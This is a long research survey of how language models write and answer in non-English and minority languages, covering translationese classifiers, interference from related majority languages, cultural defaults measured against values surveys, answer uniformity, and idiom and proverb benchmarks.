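Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked whether text that models write freely looks translated. They trained separate classifiers for German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English using only human-written texts, half by native writers and half by translators. Classifiers trained on machine translations might have learned patterns specific to one translation program instead of the general signs of translation.

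For every language except Pashto, the texts were passages of about 2,000 tokens from debates in the European Parliament. The classifier looks at features such as sentence length, the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of individual function words and the order of word classes. It avoids words that reveal the topic. It labels a text as translated if

Σ wᵢxᵢ + b > 0

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ the weight that training gave it and b a constant. In German, the feature with the largest weight is *auch* ("also"), at −0.327, so frequent use of it marks a text as native. *Äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200 and marks a text as translated. On human texts that it had not seen, the classifier was right in more than 99% of cases in German, Spanish, Greek and English.

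Valentini and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 the first sentence of a parliamentary speech and asked them to continue it. Both models are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Native speakers wrote the German and Spanish instructions in their own words, so that a translated prompt could not influence the result. For comparison, both models translated human speeches from English. The table shows the percentage of texts that the classifiers labelled as translated.

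| Language | Written by Gemini | Written by Llama | Translated by Gemini | Translated by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.2 | 37.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish | 56.6 | 34.7 | 99.6 | 95.3 |

Some of the models' English was also labelled as translated, so part of the effect comes from machine writing in general. Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller collection of speeches, all by confirmed native speakers. The new English classifier flagged little or none of the models' English, but German output still scored well above English.

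Both models therefore write German and Spanish that often resembles a translation, but much less consistently than real translations do. This counts against the idea that they write an English text internally and then translate it. The pattern would fit a partial influence of English or training on translated text.

The differences are mostly in common words. Both models rarely used *äußerst*, but they used *auch* at a rate closer to translators' than to native writers'. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences removes the oddities people notice but not the shifts in word frequency, which go unnoticed.

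The Spanish figure for Llama is probably too low. The classifier flagged Google Translate's Spanish versions of Llama's English speeches as translated less often than the speeches Llama wrote in Spanish, although the Google Translate versions were all translations. Llama's texts contain unusually few articles and use *el* ("the") less than half as often as Gemini's or human texts. The classifier treats a high rate of *el* as a sign of translation, so this shortage makes Llama's texts look native even when they contain translationese.

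Valentini and colleagues also had native speakers label 60 single sentences in each language, drawn from all the kinds of text in the study. The German annotator marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated, while the classifier marked 60.2% of its passages. For Llama's German, the annotator marked 37.5% and the classifier 37.6%. In Spanish, the annotator marked 28.6% for each model, half the classifier's rate for Gemini and slightly below its rate for Llama.

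These percentages would fit three sentences out of eight and two out of seven, so one different answer would have changed them a lot. The annotators also co-wrote the study, and they judged single sentences, while the classifier had whole passages. The check is consistent with readers overlooking much of this translationese, but it is too small to establish that they do.

### Lower rates in Greek and Pashto

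Valentini and colleagues found that generated text looked less translated in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. If a shortage of text were all that mattered, the reverse should have been true. The result is more surprising because Google Translate produced the Greek and Pashto instructions, and a translated prompt should push a model towards translationese if it has any effect.

One explanation from Valentini and colleagues is that the models saw less translated text in these languages. English–German and English–Spanish are among the most common pairs in parallel data, so the models may have learned to treat translated German and Spanish as normal. This explanation is plausible for Greek but doubtful for Pashto, since translations can make up a large share of the web text in the smallest languages. To help settle the question, they propose repeating the test on models whose training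 mix is public.

They also point to word order, which is very flexible in Greek and Pashto, so an English-like order is one of several acceptable choices. But this flexibility also means English can influence a text more without causing an error, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found in Greek. A classifier that counts patterns should detect when one permitted order is too frequent, and the Greek classifier separated human translations from originals with 99.95% accuracy.

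English patterns may also be harder to suppress in languages that resemble English. Guo and colleagues found evidence against this, since vocabulary was further from the human baseline in Chinese than in French. However, the two studies measured different things, and a model's Chinese can be unnatural without looking translated.

The Pashto result also comes from a weaker classifier, which was 87.5% accurate. It was trained on 800 texts, compared with 5,600 for Greek, and its native examples were Wikipedia articles, some of which may be translations. If so, the classifier learned to treat some signs of translation as signs of native writing. It labelled 83% of Gemini's translations into Pashto and 78% of Llama's as translated, while the Greek classifier did so for 100% and 92.2%. Measurement error may therefore explain part of the low rate in Pashto. The Greek result doesn't have these problems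 and is much stronger evidence.

The classifiers also label every text as either native or translated, even clumsy Pashto that resembles neither, so a low rate of translated labels does not mean that the Pashto is good. Correctness seems to track a language's number of speakers more closely. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested how well models add endings to invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four, was the hardest for the models but not for people. A model may therefore make more mistakes in a smaller language while showing fewer signs of translation.

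### Translationese from fine-tuning

Researchers can more easily test whether translated training text causes translationese by studying machine translation. Models learn to translate during fine-tuning, a part of post-training, from examples that are usually human translations, and researchers can change these examples and retrain the model. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for English into Chinese and German into English.

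Li and colleagues had three professional translators mark unnatural passages in several models' translations of 300 documents, distinguishing them from plain mistranslations. For example, one model translated "suffer" in a sentence about cats with night blindness as 遭受, a literal equivalent that Chinese speakers don't normally use for an illness. The researchers counted a document as seriously affected if more than a fifth of it was unnatural. In Chinese, the share of such documents ranged from 36% for a specialised translation model to 76% for Mistral-7B, a small general model.

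When prompted to polish its own translations, GPT-4 reduced the share of affected documents from 43% to 25%. Asking for a natural style in the original translation request did not help consistently. The model can evidently produce more natural phrasing than it does when it first translates.

Li and colleagues traced this to the fine-tuning examples. The translators examined 500 of them from a widely used collection and found that more than a fifth of the text was unnatural in 40.4% of the Chinese examples and 34.2% of the English ones. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4 polish the translations in the collection and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on three versions of it. The translators ranked the results, with 1 as the best.

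| Fine-tuning examples | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original human translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Original translations polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

New translations by GPT-4 helped much less than polished ones, so the gain did not come merely from copying a stronger model. This is good evidence that unnatural training examples cause some of the translationese, although Li and colleagues did not test how much comes from earlier training.

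The German results also show that the language of the source text can interfere with generated English, despite the dominance of English. The German verb *aufwarten mit* means "to offer", but its main part looks like the verb for "wait". A model fine-tuned on the original examples wrote that amplifiers "wait with an authenticity".

The experiment tested only translation, but majority-language phrasing in free writing may have the same cause. Guo and colleagues found no open dataset of instructions and answers that people had originally written in French, and only a few in Chinese. A developer who relies on open data for a smaller language will probably fine-tune on translations, and the model may then learn to answer in the style of a translation.

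### Interference from a neighbouring language

A related majority language is often a greater threat to speakers of a minority language than English is. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and *NorEval* (2025) estimates that 10% to 15% of Norwegians use Nynorsk. The standards are similar enough for readers to understand both, but many word forms differ. For example, "Give a brief summary" is *Gi et kortfattet sammendrag* in Bokmål and *Gje eit kortfatta samandrag* in Nynorsk.

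In spring 2025, Språkrådet, the Norwegian Language Council, had four chatbots write short stories and factual texts in both standards. For its *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025), experienced proofreaders marked the errors in 68,635 words. The table gives errors per 100 words.

| Chatbot | All errors, Bokmål | All errors, Nynorsk | Grammatical errors, Bokmål | Grammatical errors, Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
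| ChatGPT 4.5 | 1.48 | 2.61 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.28 | 2.35 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Le Chat | 2.23 | 3.36 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| NorMistral | 1.35 | 2.27 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Punctuation and other technical errors were about equally common in both standards, so most of the gap comes from grammar, a category that includes word forms. Some of these errors are plainly Bokmål. NorMistral used the Bokmål *dukkene* ("the dolls") in a Nynorsk story, and ChatGPT put a possessive before its noun, which is more typical of Bokmål. But Språkrådet did not count Bokmål forms separately. It also counted switching between two permitted forms of a word as an error, and Nynorsk permits more such alternatives. The figures therefore show that the chatbots were worse at Nynorsk, but only the examples show that Bokmål was one of the reasons.

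Språkrådet recorded English influence separately and found 40 clear cases, compared with 1,453 errors. Most were word-for-word loans, such as *plutselig fanget øyet hans noe*, from "suddenly his eye caught something". The true number is higher because the proofreaders listed many such loans as stylistic problems and did not count them.

The University of Oslo trained NorMistral further on Norwegian text and used no machine-translated instructions. The model made the fewest grammatical errors in Nynorsk and had the lowest rate of English loans, although the difference in loans was not statistically significant. Despite its native training data, it also had the most trouble with coherence and phrasing in Nynorsk.

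*Der Effizienz- und Intelligenzbegriff in der Lexikographie und kuenstlichen Intelligenz* (2024) tested ChatGPT on writing dictionary entries in Galician, a language of north-western Spain, and found that much of the text was in Portuguese and some in Spanish. Related languages also affect comprehension. *HKCanto-Eval* (2025) found that words that sound alike in Mandarin misled models about Cantonese pronunciation. In *DeepSEA* (2026), models solving mathematics problems in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, sometimes gave a word the meaning it has in a larger related language, though this was not the main type of error.

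*I have seen the professor* (2026), an article in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, reports on a Pompeu Fabra University study that tested six models for Spanish interference in Catalan. Each of the 160 test sentences required a choice of preposition that Catalan speakers often find difficult. Spanish puts *a* before a person who is the object of a verb, as in *he visto al profesor* ("I have seen the professor"), where *al* combines *a* and *el* ("the"). Standard Catalan generally doesn't, so the sentence is *he vist el professor*. Multilingual models made errors that followed Spanish in 55% of cases and other errors in 4%.

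The rate in ordinary Catalan text would be far lower, because the researchers chose constructions that cause doubt. The contrast between 55% and 4% still suggests Spanish influence, since a model that was merely weak in Catalan should not make mistakes that nearly all follow Spanish.

Models trained on a single language also made errors in 27% of cases. These errors are very unlikely to come from Spanish training text, but the models could have learned them from Catalan writers. Ara's *The evolution of Catalan* describes research on this same use of *a* among speakers, which found that Spanish influences the Catalan of every age group. A model that writes *he vist al professor* may therefore be repeating what many Catalans say. Whether that is an error depends on whether the standard is grammar books or everyday speech, and training a model on more everyday Catalan would not necessarily make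 it follow grammar books more closely.

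## Majority cultures as the default in minority-language answers

A model can write Catalan with no influence from Spanish grammar and still answer as if the reader lived in the United States. A model's cultural default is the culture whose facts, values or customs its answers reflect when the prompt doesn't name a culture.

Treating a majority culture as the default can cause three kinds of mistake. A model may get facts about a place wrong, for instance by describing American rules to someone who asks in Welsh how to register a birth. It may express values common in another society, for instance by urging a young adult to move out where most families expect grown children to stay. It may also break customs of address and politeness. German speakers choose between *du* and *Sie*, where English has only "you", and a model that follows English informality may use *du* in a letter to an official.

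Tests of factual knowledge count a model's errors. Questions about values have no right answers, so researchers usually compare its responses with surveys of people. Neither kind of test covers forms of address, because the model's answer is usually a name or a number on a scale.

### One language, several cultures

The language of a question is only a rough clue to the culture of the person asking. Someone who asks in Arabic about wedding customs could be in Morocco, Egypt or Jordan. Arabic speakers who live outside the Arab world may also prefer answers that fit where they live, as Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Having Beer after Prayer?*. English is an even weaker clue. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares the advice that models give to people in ten countries, but it cannot test the effect of language separately from that of the country's name for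 Nigeria, because the Nigerian questions are in English.

Minority languages pose the opposite problem, since several languages share one country and the large values surveys publish their results by country. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 16 languages, converts country scores into language scores with a weighted average:

s(ℓ) = Σ w(c, ℓ) × s(c)

Here s(c) is the average answer in country c, and w(c, ℓ) is the share of language ℓ's native speakers who live there. This weighting is reasonable for Spanish or Arabic. But nearly all native Welsh speakers live in Britain, so Welsh would get the British average, which mostly reflects people who speak no Welsh. A model that answered Welsh prompts with the opinions of English-speaking Britain would then appear to match Welsh speakers perfectly.

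### Western names and dishes in Arabic text

Naous and colleagues made one of the first large measurements of a cultural default outside English. They collected 20,368 names, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities and other items, sorted them into Arab and Western, and took 628 sentences from Arabic posts on Twitter, each with one such item removed. In 250 of the sentences the context was clearly Arab, as in a post about Arab cooking that ends "today I made ...". The other 378 were neutral. For each sentence they calculated

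CBS = 100 × (pairs in which the model finds the Western item more probable) / (N × M)

where N and M are the numbers of Arab and Western items. With 50 dishes of each kind there are 2,500 pairs. A model that always preferred the Arab dish would score 0, which is close to ideal for the sentences about Arab life.

Most of the models scored between 40 and 60 on those sentences, about the same as on the neutral ones. A model that ignored culture would score about 50, so these results are better evidence that the models failed to use the Arab context than that they preferred Western items, which is how Naous and colleagues describe them. Other tests did show unequal treatment. When the models wrote stories about characters with Arab names, they often used the adjective "poor", while "wealthy" was more typical of stories about characters with Western names.

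Even models trained only on Arabic scored high for Western bias, though most multilingual ones scored higher. To find out why, Naous and colleagues built simple word-counting models from six Arabic text collections and gave them the same test. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, largely because many of its articles are about Western subjects. International news and web text came next, and local news and tweets were the least Western. More text in a language therefore doesn't necessarily bring in more of its speakers' culture, which matters for small languages that depend heavily on Wikipedia. Naous and colleagues also found that Arabic sentences with an English-like structure could push models further towards Western items, so translationese may affect content as well as style.

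The models in that study, which range from multilingual BERT to GPT-4, are now old. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 short factual questions in 11 language groups. The questions came from native sources instead of being translated from English, which made it harder for models to rely on what they knew from English text. Models with strong multilingual skills still did markedly worse on some cultural knowledge. They were often very confident about unfamiliar facts, and could answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Letting them look up documents helped only a little and unevenly. *CultureScope* (2025) likewise found, for Spanish and Chinese, that command of the language did not guarantee knowledge of the culture, and that longer reasoning did not reliably fill the gaps.

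### Comparisons with values surveys

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morals. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) put ten of its questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models and found their answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country often brought its answers closer to that country's. All the prompts were in English, so the study did not show whether changing the language would have the same effect.

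Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that a model could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and English. However, a different answer is not necessarily closer to what speakers of the language think. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, separated the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of naming a culture. They gave ten models 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who studied work-related values. Native speakers corrected the translations into ten languages besides English, and each language represented one country. Some prompts asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human", while others named a nationality.

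For each question they calculated the correlation between the models' answers and people's across the 11 countries:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ is the model's average answer for country i, yᵢ is the average answer of people there, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all countries. A value of 1 means the two averages rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers left out questions whose answers hardly differ between countries, and for Hofstede's survey they used six scores that each combine four questions. The table gives the averages over all models.

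| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede's survey |
|---|---|---|
| In the country's language, no nationality named | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| In the country's language, nationality named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| In English, nationality named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Prompting a model in a language is not enough to make its answers reflect the norms of that language's speakers. Changing the prompt language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes bore little relation to actual differences between the countries. English prompts that named the nationality worked best. One possible reason is that much of the models' training text about other cultures is in English and often describes those cultures from outside. Asked for an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama, asked to reply as a Russian, began several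 replies with "Comrade".

The correlation across countries can't show whether the answers are at the right level, because r could still be 1 if a model rated every country two points too tolerant. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also compares the pattern of answers over 23 questions with the pattern in each country. The table shows how closely the answers for five countries matched those of people in that country and those of people in Germany.

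| Country and language | Asked in the language: match with own country | Asked in the language: match with Germany | Nationality named in English: match with own country | Nationality named in English: match with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| China, Chinese | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| India, Hindi | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
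| Iran, Persian | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

When asked in Arabic, the models gave answers that resembled German opinion far more than Egyptian opinion. Naming the nationality reversed this for Egypt but for none of the other four countries, and it made the match slightly worse for India. The Egyptian figures rest on fewer questions because the survey did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or sex before marriage.

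The models' answers leaned towards those of people in Germany, and also towards those of people in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, who answer much like Germans, though the similarity is weaker for Japan. Models from American, French and Chinese companies behaved alike, giving neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, people's answers varied more across countries than the models' did. The coefficient of variation was 0.59 for people, compared with 0.10 for the models when only the language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the nationality.

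The default is not always Western. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists a Western lean as a recurring result but cites a study by Masoud and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's survey matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. A model's default may therefore be a mix of values that matches no single country's.

All 11 languages in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study are national languages, so the results apply to minority languages only by inference. If prompting in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, does not produce answers that reflect Indian views, there is little reason to expect prompting in Breton to produce answers that reflect Breton speakers' views. Naming the culture in the prompt could also help less for Breton, since training data contains far less about what its speakers think.

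### Newer models and political questions

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté collected their answers in late 2024 and April 2025. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It paired one language with several countries, for example Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, so it could test the effect of naming a country while the language stayed the same. Naming the country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards residents' answers. The effect also depended on whether the prompt identified the country as the user's, told the model to play someone from it, or asked how people there would answer.

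Improving models' language skills hasn't solved the problem either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared successive models from Google's Gemma family and from OpenAI. As the models improved, their answers in Portuguese moved closer to survey results, but other languages showed no consistent trend.

*Clash of Languages* measured where models place the neutral position on 14 political topics and found that the differences between languages followed no consistent direction across related topics. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or reverse their relative positions. If each language carried a fixed national outlook, the differences between two languages should point the same way on related topics.

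### Moral judgements in different languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) asked whether models apply English moral norms in other languages. Four models completed a 36-statement questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages, rating how well each statement described them on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity.

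The scores varied by language and model. Mistral NeMo's average for care, for example, was 3.97 in English, French, Spanish and Russian but 3.13 in Arabic, Persian, Japanese and Chinese. Aksoy concludes that models do not impose English norms uniformly. However, variation alone is weak evidence that models reflect local morals, because poorer comprehension of the statements in Japanese, for instance, could also change the answers. English scores were also close to those in most other languages except Spanish, and this similarity would fit some English influence.

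Aksoy's comparison of the models with 100 people in each of six languages is more informative. The models' answers were closest to people's in English and furthest from them in Arabic and Japanese. The models therefore did not simply repeat their English judgements, but they did not reproduce those of Arabic or Japanese speakers either. All four models are now old, and none of the languages is a minority language in the countries compared. The nearest evidence for smaller languages comes from Agarwal and colleagues (2024), whose work Rigouts Terryn and Bulté review. Agarwal's team tested moral dilemmas in six languages and found the most pronounced biases in languages with fewer resources.

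### Survey averages as a standard

A national average is a questionable guide to what a model should say. If half of a country's people choose 1 on a ten-point scale and half choose 10, the average is 5.5, a view that nobody holds. *Multilingual != Multicultural* avoids this problem by comparing the full spread of answers. A more serious objection is that surveys record what people believe, not whether they are right. A model that matched every national average would tell users in some countries that homosexuality is hardly ever justifiable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté take no position on whether answers should vary with the language, and who may decide such questions is a political matter.

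Surveys may also measure a model's values badly. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) challenges the use of closed multiple-choice questions for this purpose. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as unimportant, explaining that an AI needs none, so Rigouts Terryn and Bulté analysed only prompts that asked for a human perspective. Translations of the same survey question can also differ in meaning. The official German version of a question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic one refers to sex outside marriage.

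*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that direct survey questions partly measured evasion. Llama refused up to 30% of them, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. When the models instead had to choose between two courses of action in a described situation, they leaned even further towards secular values and self-expression. In this case, evasive answers had therefore hidden part of the models' Western lean.

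These objections are stronger against treating the averages as a target than against using them to detect a default. Answers that follow German opinion whenever the prompt is in Arabic need an explanation, whatever a model should say to an Egyptian about religion or politics. The objections hardly apply to facts about a place.

### Sameness across answers

Defaults also reduce variety, because a model that keeps returning to the same assumptions gives many users much the same answer. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) reported evidence in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* that languages with little training text do not get the most uniform answers, even though models have fewer examples to draw on in those languages. They gave 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 30 open-ended prompts in each of 13 languages and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model.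 They compared these with about three human answers per prompt.

A separate program converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Answers with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. Repeated answers from one model averaged 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. This comparison is uneven because it compares one model with many people, but answers from different models were also more alike than people's, at 0.750.

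In all 13 languages, answers from a single model were more alike than answers from different people. The gap in similarity was smallest in Basque, at 0.076, and largest in Russian, at 0.270. Basque was also the only language in which answers from different models were less alike than answers from different people. Davey and colleagues then measured each model's competence in a language by how well it translated into that language from English. The gap was about 0.036 wider for each standard deviation increase in competence, meaning that the more competent a model was in a language, the less varied its text was relative to people's.

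Davey and colleagues found that stronger models write more uniform text within a given language, but not that bigger languages get more uniform text. When they averaged competence and the gap for each language, the two were unrelated, and the number of Wikipedia articles in a language did not reliably predict the gap either. Basque fits the idea that a small language may get more varied output, but it is the only truly low-resource language of the 13, and its prompts covered different topics from those in other languages.

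Some of the variety also came from the smallest models producing incoherent strings in Basque and Japanese, which count as diverse because they resemble nothing else. Leaving out models that often answered in the wrong language did not weaken the relationship between competence and uniformity, but this check would miss nonsense in the right language. Davey and colleagues do not claim that greater competence causes the uniformity. If it does, better models for Basque or Welsh could give speakers of those languages more correct but more repetitive text.

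The language a model reasons in also affects how varied its answers are. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested four models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models wrote these steps in 15 languages but still answered in English. Xu and Zhang sampled 15 answers to each open-ended question and counted how many were distinct. Qwen3-8B averaged 4.3 distinct answers when it reasoned in English, 5.8 when it reasoned in Occitan, a minority language of southern France, and 6.6 when each of the 15 answers used a different reasoning language. Gains tended to be larger for languages in which the model's hidden states were further from those for English, and answer quality fell only slightly.

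Mixing reasoning languages also widened the range of answers to questions from the World Values Survey. Xu and Zhang measured this range with entropy, scaled so that 0 means the same answer every time and 100 means an even spread over all the options. Mixing languages raised entropy from 40 to 59 for Qwen3-8B. For the larger Qwen3-32B, asking for novel answers gave a higher score than mixing languages, 53 compared with 50. A model that picked options at random would score close to 100, so more varied answers don't show that reasoning in Occitan brings in the views of Occitan speakers.

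## Idioms and proverbs

An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning differs from the meaning of its words. In Bangla, for example, a "moon of the new-moon night" is a person or thing that one rarely sees. A proverb is a fixed saying that offers advice or a general truth, often figuratively. Idioms and proverbs belong to a culture as much as to a language, so they test both a model's phrasing and its cultural knowledge.

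A model has to learn each idiom separately, because knowing the words is not enough to understand it. Most idioms are also rare. In *Improving Machine Translation of Idioms*, Santamaría Montesinos, Buján and colleagues (2026) found only six examples of the Galician *outra vaca no millo* ("another cow in the cornfield") in a major collection of Galician texts, even though the idiom is culturally significant.

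Proverbs with the same meaning also use different images in different cultures. English speakers say that the apple doesn't fall far from the tree when a child resembles a parent. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (Liu, Koto and colleagues, 2023) lists an Indonesian counterpart about bamboo shoots that stay close to their clump, and a Chinese one about dragons, phoenixes and rats.

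A model that hasn't learned a minority language's idiom may translate the majority language's idiom word for word. In Spanish, a distracted person is "in the clouds" (*estar en las nubes*), while the Galician idiom is *estar nas verzas*, "to be in the cabbages". A model that writes *estar nas nubes* for this meaning is expressing a Spanish idiom in Galician words and grammar.

Handling idioms involves recalling what they mean, telling from context whether a writer means them figuratively, translating them, and using them unprompted. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Most research covers recall and interpretation in context, although majority-language bias appears mainly in what a model writes.

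### Figurative and literal uses in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on recall and reading in context with a dataset called MIDI. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, about 100 or more in each. For each idiom, they wrote a sentence that uses it figuratively and, where possible, another that uses the same words literally. In English, "He kicked the bucket" could mean that a man died or that his foot hit a pail. The idioms also appear in short dialogues, bringing the total to 8,378 contexts.

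For each context, a model chose among four meanings: a correct figurative one, an incorrect figurative one, a correct literal one and an incorrect literal one. Random guessing would score 25%. The high-resource languages were Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the medium-resource languages were Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The 12 low-resource languages and dialects included Yoruba, Tamil, Persian and Minangkabau, a language of western Sumatra. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

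| Model | High, figurative | High, literal | Medium, figurative | Medium, literal | Low, figurative | Low, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 | 99.2 | 72.1 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 97.2 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 96.9 | 43.8 | 96.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| Mixtral | 79.4 | 67.0 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 60.1 |
| Average of nine models | 76.0 | 42.8 | 64.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 44.5 |

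In low-resource languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly interpreted 94.8% of figurative uses of idioms but only 52.9% of literal ones. To find out why, Almheiri and colleagues tested which meaning models chose when idioms appeared without context. Gemini favored the figurative meaning by 79 percentage points, while Mixtral, which did best on literal uses, showed almost no preference. High figurative scores therefore come partly from a tendency to read any familiar idiom figuratively. This tendency is a weakness in using context rather than a transfer of one language's norms to another.

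Across figurative and literal uses combined, Gemini scored 90.2% in medium-resource languages, 73.9% in low-resource ones and 69.4% in high-resource ones. To explain this unexpected order, Almheiri and colleagues suggest that training text in medium-resource languages may be cleaner, which they did not test, or that the mix of questions may have favoured these languages. In the medium-resource group, none of the Vietnamese idioms and only about half of the Indonesian ones have a literal use, so literal questions, which are harder, make up a third of the contexts, compared with half in the high-resource group.

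The mix of figurative and literal uses explains only part of the medium group's lead. If both uses count equally, Gemini's score in that group falls to 85.7%, still far above its 69.4% in the high group. Most of the remaining difference comes from literal questions, which Gemini answered correctly much more often in Indonesian and UAE Arabic than in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The choice of idioms or the answer options could be responsible. Annotators wrote the options to fit the dialogues, and the literal option did not always match the separate sentence, especially in Japanese. This mismatch may also partly explain why the models scored higher with dialogues, by 7 points in low-resource languages.

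The overall scores are therefore poor evidence of how the amount of training text affects a model's understanding of idioms. Figurative uses allow a fairer comparison, because every language has them. The open model Gemma 3 scored about the same on these in the high and medium groups, but 20 points lower in the low group. Gemini's score dropped by only about 4 points.

Much of Gemma's difficulty with idioms comes from not having learned their meanings. When it had to recall an idiom's figurative meaning without context, it was right 96.4% of the time in high-resource languages and 67.3% in low-resource ones. When the prompt included a context and the English meaning, its score in low-resource languages rose to 91.2%. Supplying the meaning almost gives the answer away, but the gain shows that Gemma could usually choose the right option once it had the meaning.

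Native speakers of nine of the languages answered questions on a tenth of the idioms and averaged 94%. The best commercial model for each language averaged 81% on the same questions, and the best open model 72%. In Yoruba, native speakers scored 96%, the best commercial model 89% and the best open model 23%, which is no better than guessing. The sample had only about ten idioms in most languages, so the figures for individual languages are rough.

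MIDI's dialogues provide some evidence about how well models write, which its questions do not test. GPT-5 drafted the dialogues and native speakers revised them. In Yoruba, Minangkabau and UAE Arabic, the drafts were almost unusable, and the speakers rewrote nearly all of the text. Yet GPT-5.2, a later version, picked the right meaning for 86.7% of figurative uses in low-resource languages. A model can evidently recognise idioms in a language much better than it can write a natural conversation around them. Almheiri and colleagues do not describe what was wrong with the drafts, so majority-language influence is only one possible cause.

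### Recall and understanding of proverbs

Later proverb research builds on MAPS, a dataset released by Liu and colleagues in 2023. It has 2,313 proverbs in English, German, Russian, Bengali (Bangla), Chinese and Indonesian, each with a short conversation and two interpretations, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-3.5 drafted the conversations, and annotators rewrote all of those in English, Chinese, Russian and Bengali. The need to rewrite even the English conversations suggests that some of the rewriting in such projects reflects annotators' standards and the difficulty of the task, not only the model's weakness in a language.

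Liu and colleagues tested recall by removing the last word of each proverb and having models supply it. The models knew many more proverbs in English and Chinese than in the other languages. But models that completed more proverbs in a language were not necessarily better at interpreting them in conversation. Most models also did badly when asked which of the same two interpretations the speaker did *not* mean. Some of their earlier correct answers may therefore have come from a preference for the more fitting interpretation, without a secure understanding of the proverb.

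Liu and colleagues also tried to separate problems of language from problems of culture. They translated the Chinese proverbs and conversations into English by machine, corrected the translations by hand and replaced Chinese names with English ones. They then calculated

culture gap = | A_translated − max(A_Chinese, A_English) |

A_translated is a model's accuracy on the corrected translations, A_Chinese its accuracy on the Chinese originals, and A_English its accuracy on proverbs that were originally English. The gap was 5.7 points for mT0, a multilingual model, and 19.4 for LLaMA-2, which is mainly English. Because a person had corrected the translations, Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to culture. However, the English proverbs differ from the Chinese ones and may be easier. This matters most for LLaMA-2, which scored close to chance in Chinese, so its gap compares two different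 sets of proverbs. All the models in the study are now old.

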